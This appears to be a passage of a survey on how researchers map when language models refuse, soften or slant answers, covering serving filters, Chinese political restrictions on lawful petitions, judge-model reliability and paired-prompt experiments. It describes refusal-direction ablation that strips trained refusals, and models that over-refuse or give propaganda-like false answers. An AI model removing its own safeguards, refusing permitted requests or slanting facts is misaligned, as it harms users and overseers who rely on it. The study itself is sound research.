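# Mapping the decision boundaries of learned content restrictions in language models

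## What a content restriction is and what it means to map its boundary

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi answer most requests, decline some, and give guarded or partial answers to others. Part of this pattern comes from software around the model. The rest comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it tends to withhold or alter answers on certain content. This tendency is a learned content restriction. Developers publish general policies on what their models should decline, but nobody publishes an exact list of the prompts at which a model stops answering. Probably nobody has one, because the tendency comes from many training examples and no written rule sets its boundary. Researchers therefore map the boundary themselves, by varying prompts and recording the responses, or by examining the numbers that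 a model computes while it processes a prompt.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a boundary in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help an ordinary citizen organise a lawful petition. Kimi set out a practical framework when the request named Canadian cities, but withheld that help and pointed the user to official channels when it named Chinese cities. Only the place names and the words for the government differed. In one petition pair, for example, residents of either Ottawa and Calgary or Dalian and Xiamen sign at tables, at a scheduled time, for or against their government's campaign-finance rules. Across four Chinese-developed models, moving a request from a foreign setting to China raised refusals by about 62 percentage points.

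Two prompts that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair. If the model gives them different kinds of response, a boundary lies between them.

### Where a restriction can enter

The petition pair does not show where the restriction is implemented, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish the effects of the model's weights from those of the provider's service. The restriction could be in any of four places.

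Pretraining is the earliest stage that can restrict what a model says. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text, and whoever selects the text decides what the model never sees. A model with no data on an event cannot describe it, however permissive its later training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) adds that there is no value-neutral model to recover beneath the later training, because the text already carries the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its sources.

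Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and on people's preferences between responses. Both kinds of training update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the common view that the result is a removable filter over a neutral core.

The system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make the model refuse much more often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama-2 7B on harmful requests after weakening its trained refusals. The model complied with 22.6 per cent of the requests with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9 per cent without it. Alibaba's Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal,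 complied at similar rates with the prompt (79.2 per cent) and without it (74.8 per cent). The prompts' wording may not fully explain this difference, since further analysis in the paper suggests that model families also differ in how they respond to system-level instructions in general.

A serving-layer filter is software that blocks or replaces text on its way into or out of the model. It can often be recognized because its response doesn't look like a refusal written by a model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API returns an error code and the message "Content Exists Risk" for some correctly formatted requests. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, reports the same error code from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on sensitive prompts.

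Filters on hosted models can be crude. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the services for two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, rejected most or all of the largest batches of ordinary encyclopedia text as high-risk or unsafe. Moonshot's filter let one prompt through twice, then blocked ten identical requests in a row. Western services have the problem too. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 records that got through. Counting those blocks as the model's own refusals would confuse the filter's behavior with the model's. Liu and colleagues do count platform blocks as refusals, which fairly describes what a user experiences but doesn't help locate a restriction in the weights.

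China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has been in force since November 2025 and covers all of these stages except the system prompt. Providers must drop any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and must filter the remainder before training. The standard suggests safety fine-tuning and requires keyword or classifier checks on what users type. Its assessment annex also calls for two banks of test questions, at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second bank must include questions on China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, so models are not meant to refuse every question on those subjects. Because each provider writes its own questions, two compliant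 models could have different boundaries. The annex also calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly, so a filter's boundary can move while the model's weights stay the same.

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets what the model learned in pretraining and post-training, but not the provider's filter or system prompt. The new operator may supply a system prompt, and a device maker may add a filter, as the Chinese standard requires for services that run on the device. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, has some restrictions in its weights and others in server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app, according to Lin. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that R1's political restrictions carry over to models distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs), which suggests that training is at least one source.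 The most direct way to separate the layers is to run the weights on one's own hardware with a known system prompt and no filter.

### The boundary as a set of prompts

For a given prompt *x*, a model does not hold one fixed response. It computes probabilities, token by token, and the software draws a response from them. Sort every possible response into one of three classes: answer, soften and refuse. A refusal openly declines the request. Softening covers any response short of refusal that withholds or weakens what the user asked for. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses in each class gives three numbers with

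*p*(answer | *x*) + *p*(soften | *x*) + *p*(refuse | *x*) = 1,

and the most likely class is

*k*(*x*) = the class *c* for which *p*(*c* | *x*) is largest.

The decision boundary is the set of prompts at which *k* changes. If prompts varied smoothly, the two largest probabilities would be equal there. But prompts are strings of words, so exact ties are rare, and investigators instead locate the boundary between two neighbouring prompts *x* and *x′* for which *k*(*x*) ≠ *k*(*x′*). Investigators choose what counts as a neighbour, such as a prompt with a different city, a synonym or a translation. The three probabilities also shift with the system prompt and the sampling settings, so a boundary is specific to a model in a particular configuration.

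Because models sample their output, the same prompt can fall on different sides of the boundary in different runs, which makes the boundary a band rather than a line. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens). Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts changed class at least once. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, which gives probabilities of roughly 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. An auditor who tried that prompt once would therefore miss the most likely class, a partial answer, about 45 per cent of the time. Another prompt drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, and twenty draws are too few to tell which side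 of the boundary it belongs on.

The band is much wider for some topics than for others. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agree, and found that 89 per cent of the copyright requests were unstable but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Some of this variation is measurement error, because a judge model (a language model that classifies another model's responses) labelled the responses. At the lowest temperature, where the output should barely vary, at least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5 7B came from the judge alone. Kimi's two petition answers were single draws at the provider's default temperature, so they can illustrate a boundary, but establishing it requires an average over many pairs.

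With three classes, there is also more than one boundary, and a study that records only refusals will miss some of them. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit political refusals and excludes "soft censorship" such as historical revisionism or selective omission. A model would appear less restricted on such a map if it replaced a refusal with a fluent but slanted answer that follows an approved narrative.

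Merging classes also moves the boundary. Suppose the probabilities for a prompt are 0.4 for answering, 0.3 for softening and 0.3 for refusing. Answering is the most likely class, but a study that counted softening as refusal would give the merged class a probability of 0.6 and put the prompt on the other side of the boundary. Kimi's reply about the Chinese petition raises this difficulty. Liu and colleagues code a bare redirection to official channels as a refusal, but under a definition that requires the model to decline openly, it would be a deflection, which is a form of softening.

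### Local and global maps

Testing close to a decision boundary predates chat assistants. Around 2020, researchers in natural language processing began to build contrast sets by slightly editing test items, usually so that the correct label changed, to see whether the model's decision changed too. Work on over-refusal, where a model refuses requests that its developer's policy would allow, took up a similar idea. XSTest consists largely of safe prompts that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench extends the approach to a much larger collection and reports how often a model rejects harmless prompts.

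A rejection rate of this kind is a global measure. It is an average over a set of prompts and depends heavily on which prompts are included. A local map starts from one prompt and records which small changes flip the response. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) show in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that two models can have nearly the same rejection rate but differ greatly in local behaviour. They took 2,000 borderline but harmless prompts from existing benchmarks, wrote five paraphrases of each, and treated the model as a function that returns either "accept" or "reject". For every rejected prompt, they found the five nearest accepted prompts and scored how differently the model processed them. Mistral 7B rejected 4.65 per cent of the corpus and Qwen 3 8B rejected 4.66 per cent, but 41 per cent of Mistral's rejections counted as severe contradictions of accepted neighbours,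 compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's.

The test for whether a paraphrase kept its meaning was fairly loose, so some apparent contradictions may reflect real differences between prompts. The labels may also be imprecise, since they came from a search for stock refusal phrases. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference between two cases with identical rates.

Local maps can also mislead, because the boundary may lie outside the prompts they cover. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, an earlier model in the GLM series, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of the paper's English prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including provocative questions about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. An auditor who tested only prompts similar to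 the English ones, however thoroughly, would have found no boundary.

### Activations, directions and interventions

Prompt experiments show where a boundary falls, and researchers study activations to find out what produces it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's activation. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. If so, an activation's position along a particular direction can serve as a score for a concept such as harmfulness or the language of the text.

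Suppose a model represented each prompt with two numbers instead of thousands, so that each prompt was a point on a graph. Harmless prompts cluster around (1, 2) and refused prompts around (5, 5). The arrow from the harmless centre to the refused centre is (4, 3), with length 5. Arditi and colleagues compute this kind of arrow in real models as the difference between two average activations, and call it the refusal direction. Measured along the arrow, the harmless centre scores 2 and the refused centre scores 7.

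A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In the graph-paper example, it might be the rule "refused if the score exceeds 4.5". An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

Activation steering adds the arrow to a dot. A harmless prompt at (3, 1), with a score of 3, moves to (7, 4), with a score of 8. If the score governs behaviour, the model should now refuse a harmless request. Ablation instead removes the part of each activation that lies along the arrow, so every score becomes zero. Both centres land on the same point, (−0.6, 0.8), and nothing later in the computation can depend on the difference between them. If refusals disappear, the behaviour depended on that direction, but if they persist, the model can produce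 them some other way.

The threshold of 4.5 divides activations, so it matches the decision boundary, which divides prompts, only to the extent that the score determines which kind of response the model gives.

### A few shared features or many separate habits

There are two competing explanations of what produces the boundary. In the first, refusal depends on a few features shared across topics. The model computes something like a single score for "this is to be refused", and the prompt's details matter only through their effect on that score. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models. Ablating one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

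In the other picture, a model has many separate habits, each tied to its own topic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found Chinese models that refuse questions about Tiananmen however they are framed, even when asked plainly what happened there. Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, refused more as the prompts grew more provocative. A graded response like this fits a shared score with a threshold. All-or-nothing refusal on one subject looks more like a habit tied to that subject, but a shared score that the topic alone pushes to its maximum would produce the same behaviour, so prompts alone can't distinguish the two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes something in between, "concept cones", which are families of directions that can each control refusal.

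If a few features determine when a model's restrictions apply, an auditor should be able to predict its behavior on untested topics from a modest number of well-chosen tests. If the restrictions are separate habits, the auditor has to test each topic and can miss a restriction that the model inherited on an obscure subject.

The dispute is hard to settle because "low-dimensional", the usual term for the simpler picture, has three meanings. Behaviour is low-dimensional when a few features of the prompt are enough to predict the response. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, three features (the country, whether the request involved organising others, and whether it opposed the government), together with adjustments for model and topic, accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in refusals by Chinese-developed models. The representation is low-dimensional when the activations behind different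 refusals lie along the same few directions. Control is low-dimensional when pushing the activations along one direction changes behaviour on every topic.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in activation space for each of 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Many of the directions differed substantially. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the refusals were worded.

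The graph paper example shows how this can happen. Moving the dot at (3, 1) right by 2 units raises its score from 3 to 4.6, past the threshold, and moving it up by 3 units instead raises the score to 4.8. The two moves are perpendicular, but both end in a refusal because each has a component along the arrow that determines the score. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can trigger refusal, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Joad and colleagues studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones, where the directions might separate further.

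The opposite combination is also possible. A model could refuse nearly everything about one country through dozens of responses learned separately for each topic. Whether a prompt concerned that country would then predict refusal well, even though the refusals shared no internal direction, and removing one learned response would leave the others in place.

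## Classifying responses: refusals, deflections, slanted answers and false ones

Whichever method researchers use to map a boundary, they first have to classify the model's responses. There are usually too many for people to read, so a judge model classifies most of them using written rules. These rules vary so much between studies that the same response can count as a refusal in one and as full compliance in another.

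### What the response delivers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, base their taxonomy on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, for instance to decline a request politely. Coders classify a response only by what it delivers, so one that states a refusal and then completes the task counts as compliance. Full compliance delivers everything the user asked for, partial compliance delivers a recognisable part of it, and non-compliance delivers none of it. For non-compliant responses only, coders also record the reason given (none, inability, the provider's policy or ethics) and whether the refusal was explicit or implicit.

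Suppose a user asks for a plan to organise a lawful petition, covering sign-up tables, recruitment and a schedule. These invented replies illustrate the classes:

- **Explicit non-compliance:** "I can't help with that."
- **Implicit non-compliance:** a paragraph on citizens' right to express opinions through official channels, with no plan.
- **Partial compliance:** a plan for the tables and the schedule that leaves out recruitment.

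The implicit class includes responses that most readers would take as open refusals, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it", because they do not directly negate the action. An auditor who wanted to count deflections would have to split the class.

Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 3,200 responses from 16 models given the same 200 harmful prompts. Models did not comply in 77 per cent of cases, complied fully in 17 per cent and partially in 4 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent were errors from providers' filters, which the researchers set aside. About 90 per cent of the non-compliance was explicit. The scheme suits overtly harmful requests, where the main question is whether the model helped. It has no class for slanted or false answers, so a fluent answer that repeats the government's version of a protest would probably count as full compliance.

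### Where propaganda and denial go

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) defines refusal much more broadly. Its judge model labels each response "refusal" or "not refusal", and the judge's instructions list twelve kinds of response that count as refusal, including open refusal, deflection, feigned ignorance, extreme vagueness, moral lecturing and official talking points. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the reply describes New Year lanterns, street performers and fifty kinds of dumpling without mentioning the protests. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" would record that reply as an answer.

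The broad label also covers gibberish, one of the twelve kinds, so a model that breaks down looks more restricted. The instructions on facts also conflict. The judge should not assess whether a response is factually correct, but should treat denial of well-documented events as refusal. It is given only the question and the answer, so it can recognise a denial only if it already has information about the event.

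García-Ferrero and colleagues turn these labels into a score for each prompt. They sample several answers, give each refusal +1 and each non-refusal −1, and average the values, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability. A positive score means the prompt tends to produce refusals. With equal weights, three refusals and two non-refusals would give (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. A prompt that always produced propaganda would score 1, as would one that always produced an open refusal, so the score can't show where a model switches from one form of restriction to another.

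*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* scores slant separately from refusal. A judge model gives each answer a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means neutral, 3 means a noticeable Chinese Communist Party perspective alongside some facts, and 5 means party talking points that deny established facts. Refusals get 0, and the reported averages leave them out. If they were included, a model that refused half the questions and scored 5 on the rest would average 2.5 and look only moderately slanted.

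The scale has no obvious place for a deflection that takes no side. Its top score also combines slant with falsehood, although an answer can be one-sided with every fact correct, or get a date wrong without any political slant. In the same paper, human raters labeled a separate set of Chinese-language answers and could give one response several labels, including both "propaganda" and "wrong facts".

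The narrowest measure comes from *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, which introduced a dataset called PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts). Its judge sorts responses into complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal and failure, but the refusal rate counts only the first class:

refusal rate = complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + non-refusals).

The calculation excludes failures, such as irrelevant or nonsensical output, but keeps slanted answers in the denominator as non-refusals. "Partial refusal" here means that the model declines to endorse something and then explains how to do it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, that response would count as full compliance if it completed the task.

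Applying the published definitions to the same five responses gives these labels:

| Response | Li and colleagues | García-Ferrero and colleagues | *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* | *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Explicit non-compliance | Refusal | 0 | Complete refusal |
| A disclaimer, then everything the user asked for | Full compliance | Not refusal | 1 to 5, depending on slant | Partial refusal |
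| An official narrative that denies a documented event | Probably full compliance | Refusal | 5 | No refusal |
| A change of subject with no political slant | Implicit non-compliance | Refusal | No clear place | No clear place |
| Gibberish | Non-compliance | Refusal | No clear place | Failure (excluded) |

### How far coders agree

A coding scheme is only useful if different coders reach the same labels with it. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, because some matches happen by chance. Two coders who each labelled 90 per cent of responses "answer" at random would still agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

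κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers label 3,436 responses. Both chose "refusal" for 1,429 responses and another label for 1,889, so observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is 0.966. The reviewers labelled 42.9 and 43.7 per cent of responses as refusals, respectively. Chance agreement is therefore 0.429 × 0.437 + 0.571 × 0.563 = 0.509, and kappa is 0.457/0.491, or 0.93. Two people who coded a sample of 480 responses reached a kappa of 0.89, and their consensus matched the AI labels with a kappa of 0.94. People and models can evidently apply this definition of refusal consistently.

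The reviewers agreed much less about partial help. With three labels (full compliance, partial compliance and refusal), their kappa fell to 0.76, and even that overstates their agreement on partial compliance. One reviewer labelled 30 responses partial and the other labelled 383, but only five responses got that label from both. Chance alone would produce about three. When the labels are reduced to "partial" and "not partial", kappa is about 0.01.

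The main analysis avoids this problem by counting partial help as non-refusal, but the label still matters when models soften their answers instead of refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, counting partial help as non-compliance widened the gap between Chinese and foreign settings from 18 to 32 percentage points. The 32-point gap depends on the partial-help label, which the reviewers could hardly agree on in English.

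Human raters have similar trouble. Two people coded 128 Chinese-language answers for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* and agreed perfectly on refusal (kappa = 1.0). Their kappa was 0.79 on propaganda, 0.68 on accuracy, 0.54 on wrong facts and only 0.40 on evasion. To call an answer evasive, a rater has to decide what it should have contained, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

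Evasion is sometimes easier to code. Two human raters reached a kappa of 0.93 on evasion for a different set of 96 responses, from an ablation experiment. That coding offered more classes, and the raters disagreed more on neighbouring ones, with kappas of 0.46 for "partial factual" and 0.36 for "generic filler". A kappa therefore measures how consistently raters applied a label to particular material, and an auditor can't assume that it carries over to another language or set of prompts.

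### How far to trust judge models

The same 96 responses provide a test of judge models. A human rater classed 16 per cent as evasive, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini flagged 43 responses, and the human agreed on 14 of them. The human classed most of the other 29 as partly factual or generic filler, and about a fifth as accurate. Vague human standards are unlikely to explain the difference, since two people agreed closely on evasion in this set. A judge that overcounts evasion in this way would report restrictions on prompts where the model had only given an incomplete answer. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced the slant scores, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* treats those scores as relative rankings.

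Checking one judge against others may not reveal such a bias. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* compares GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of three judge models and reports agreement of 86 per cent on one model's responses and 97 per cent on another's. GPT-4o was one of the three judges, which raises its agreement with the majority, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that all three shared. Li and colleagues instead compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human labels on 100 responses and found a kappa of 0.86 on the choice between full, partial and non-compliance.

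Judge models also have learned restrictions. GPT-5.5 refused to classify about 0.5 per cent of the responses in that study, and some of the 20 models screened for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* refused to classify answers about Chinese politics. If an auditor discards those cases, the map may have gaps on the most sensitive subjects.

A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including whether responses to political prompts hedged or refused. Averaged over all the tasks, trivial changes such as asking again or adding random characters to the system prompt reversed 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

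Pushback had a far larger effect. When the researchers falsely claimed over ten turns that independent reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54 per cent of their binary verdicts on hedging and 69 per cent of those on refusal. On a five-point scale, where a reversal usually meant a move of at least two points, the figures were 32 and 50 per cent.

Most audits query the judge once and don't challenge its verdict, so the 2 to 9 per cent range is the better guide to routine instability. The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the rates, but borderline responses are common near a decision boundary. They also found that disagreement among the nine judges was a better predictor of which verdicts would change than repeated questions to one judge. An auditor could use a panel of different models to pick out the responses that most need human review.

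### One set of answers, three boundaries

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor asks a model five questions about a protest that its government censors, and samples 20 responses to each. Each of the last three columns shows the share of responses that count as restricted under a different coding.

| Question | Accurate | Slanted or false | Deflected | Refused | Refusals only | Refusals and deflections | Everything except accurate answers |
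|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. When did it happen? | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| B. What happened? | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| C. How many people died? | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| D. Who gave the orders? | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| E. Why is it censored? | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| **All 100 responses** | **32** | **22** | **24** | **22** | **22%** | **46%** | **68%** |

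The same responses give a restriction rate of 22 per cent if only refusals count as restricted, 46 per cent if deflections count too, and 68 per cent if slanted and false answers are also included. The boundary also moves if it is defined as the point where more than half of the responses become restricted. Counting only refusals puts it between questions D and E, so the question of who gave the orders appears unrestricted. Adding deflections moves it to between C and D. Adding slanted and false answers moves it to between A and B, so even the question of what happened appears restricted.

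Now suppose the auditor checks the nine slanted or false answers to question B and finds that five contain a wrong date but no slant. If those five are ordinary mistakes, the number of restricted responses to B falls from 13 to 8 out of 20, and the boundary moves again, to between B and C.

A defensible coding scheme has separate categories for refusal, deflection, partial help, slant and factual error, with a published count for each so that readers can combine them differently. Slant and accuracy need separate labels because an answer can be both slanted and false. Human coders should also label a sample in every language tested and report agreement (kappa) for each category, because it can be excellent for refusal but near zero for partial help.

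To check facts, coders need a reference account written before coding starts and a comparison question that helps tell restriction from ignorance. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* pairs questions about Tiananmen with questions about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. If a model gets as many basic facts wrong about Kent State as about Tiananmen, its errors may just reflect weak knowledge of history.

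## Controlled prompt experiments: changing one feature at a time

With a coding scheme in place, researchers can test what makes a model's response change by writing versions of a request that differ in one feature, giving each version to the same model and comparing the labels. In logs of real conversations, people who ask about protests in China may also phrase their questions differently from people who ask about protests in Canada. In an experiment, the researcher can keep the phrasing the same, so if refusals rise when only the country changes, the change of country caused the rise for that model and those prompts.

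For a request *i*, let *x*ᵢ₁ be the version with the feature and *x*ᵢ₀ the version without it. The effect of the feature is

Δᵢ = *p*(refuse | *x*ᵢ₁) − *p*(refuse | *x*ᵢ₀),

and the experiment estimates its average over many requests. The same calculation works for softening or any other class of response.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair supports only the claim that changing one feature changes the response when the rest of the prompt stays the same. A single pair is weak evidence even for that, because models sample their output. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, two responses to the same prompt get different labels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 per cent for a prompt exactly on the boundary. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not remove it. Larsen found that 5 to 12 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, changed class between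 random seeds at temperature 0, compared with 12 to 24 per cent at temperature 1. Small prompt sets can also mislead. With eight prompts, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points, and most of the effects in an eight-prompt screen for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* disappeared at 32 prompts.

Researchers can measure this noise by making a swap that shouldn't matter. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between people or groups. They specified one country for the user and another for the affected party, then swapped the two. Swapping the US side with the Chinese side tests for geopolitical bias, and swapping two neutral countries gives a baseline.

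Their measure of bias uses only the pairs whose verdicts differ. If *b* pairs move towards refusal after the exchange and *c* pairs move away from it, the measure is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*). In an invented set of 500 pairs, 440 get the same verdict both ways, 36 move towards refusal and 24 move away. The refusal rate rises by only 12/500, or 2.4 points, but the measure is 12/60, or 0.2, because 60 per cent of the changes are towards refusal. In the real data, refusal rates on the two sides differed by at most 1.7 points. Individual models still leaned one way or the other more than chance would predict, but not when the countries were neutral.

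A difference of 1.7 points is much smaller than the 62-point gap that Liu and colleagues found between requests set in China and abroad, but the two experiments measure different things. Swapping the user's country with the affected party's country leaves China in both versions, so a general reluctance about China cancels out. Liu and colleagues instead removed China from one version. When Martorell and colleagues estimated the two roles separately, they found such a reluctance. Models refused more often if either party came from China or one of its allies, even in control requests that shifted no power. Their average also covers 12 US models and many requests about work, markets and other non-political settings.

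Paired prompts can separate a model's general caution from its sensitivity to one feature. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fully refused 21.1 per cent of the prompts, but it refused one version and not the other in only 3.8 per cent of pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B fully refused 10.6 per cent of the prompts but refused only one version in 12.2 per cent of pairs. The choice of country therefore affected Qwen's refusals more, even though Qwen refused less often overall.

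Loosely matched prompts support weaker claims. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used a language model to adapt prompts on subjects sensitive in China to other countries. The seven models tested refused prompts about China and Russia most, but the paper concludes that refusals do not differ across countries. However, a prompt adapted to France may be milder or harsher than the Chinese original, and only two of the seven models came from Chinese developers. The finding therefore doesn't contradict a large gap in refusals between strictly matched prompts in Chinese models.

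A pair of prompts can also keep the same subject and change the task. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses such pairs as training data, keeping the named event or institution but changing a request for an explanation into a request for advocacy.

### Crossing several features

Testing features one at a time can't show whether a feature's effect depends on another feature. A factorial experiment tests every combination of several features, so it can measure these interactions as well as each feature's own effect. For example, Martorell and colleagues found that the models they tested refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost it, and 14.5 per cent of requests in which somebody lost power and the user gained nothing. If the two effects added up, the models would have refused 17.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 23.6 per cent,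 so something about the combination raised refusals by a further 6 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues used a factorial design to study lawful political activity by ordinary citizens. They drew on research into Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could help people act together. Their prompts varied three features:

- **Place:** China, a foreign democracy, or fictional towns such as Kingsport and Fairhaven.
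- **Collective-action potential:** half the prompts asked for help organising other people, for example in a strike, a boycott or a petition drive. The other half asked for help with solo research or writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece.
- **Stance:** support for the government's policy or opposition to it.

Crossing these features with 18 policy topics, from pension reform to voter identification, gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 political prompts. Each is about 55 words long, and the versions set in different places form minimal pairs. Twelve further prompts concern apolitical activities such as a charity book drive. The researchers gave all 228 prompts to ten models in English. They added no system prompt to the provider's default and switched reasoning modes off. Four models came from US developers (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese developers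 (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of political prompts that each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Fictional place | Organising others | Solo work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| US-developed | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
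| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The fictional towns are a control for whether any place name would raise refusals. Chinese-developed models refused requests about them about as often as requests about real foreign cities, and an equivalence test put the difference within 10 points. The gap is therefore specific to China, but it also appears in the US models, which refused 66 of their 288 requests about China and only one of the 576 set elsewhere.

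The prompts in each pair differ minimally in wording, but changing the city also changes the facts of the situation. Organising a protest is riskier in Dalian than in Calgary, so a model that learned to be cautious about users' safety could show a gap in the same direction as a model that learned Chinese political restrictions. The experiment shows that the place matters, but not which of these explanations is right.

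Stance mattered less than organising. These are the refusal percentages for the four Chinese-developed models, averaged over all three places:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solo research or writing | 23.6 | 41.7 |
| Organising others | 53.7 | 65.7 |

Organising others raised refusals by 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused peaceful mobilisation in support of the government more often than written opposition to it, which a simple rule against criticism would not explain. But they also refused 42 per cent of the written opposition, which did not involve organising anyone, so the restriction covers more than collective action.

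Organising an event is a different task from writing an article, so this comparison is less tightly controlled than the comparison of places. The apolitical prompts test whether models refuse organising requests more often even without political content. In these prompts, organising raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, or two extra refusals among 24 responses. The effect in political prompts was about 19 points larger. When the researchers treated topics as the sample, a difference that large was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.037), but when they treated the four models as the sample, it could plausibly be chance (*p* = 0.26). The result is better evidence about these four models than about Chinese-developed models in general.

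The average also combines four models that behaved very differently. Organising raised refusals by 49 percentage points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen and 19 in Kimi, but lowered them by 2 in DeepSeek, which refused about 90 per cent of requests set in China whether or not they involved other people. Doubao refused 61 per cent of requests set abroad, against 11 to 13 per cent for the other three. An auditor could summarise each model with a few features, but the features that predict Doubao's refusals would not predict DeepSeek's.

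### A change of language and a change of task

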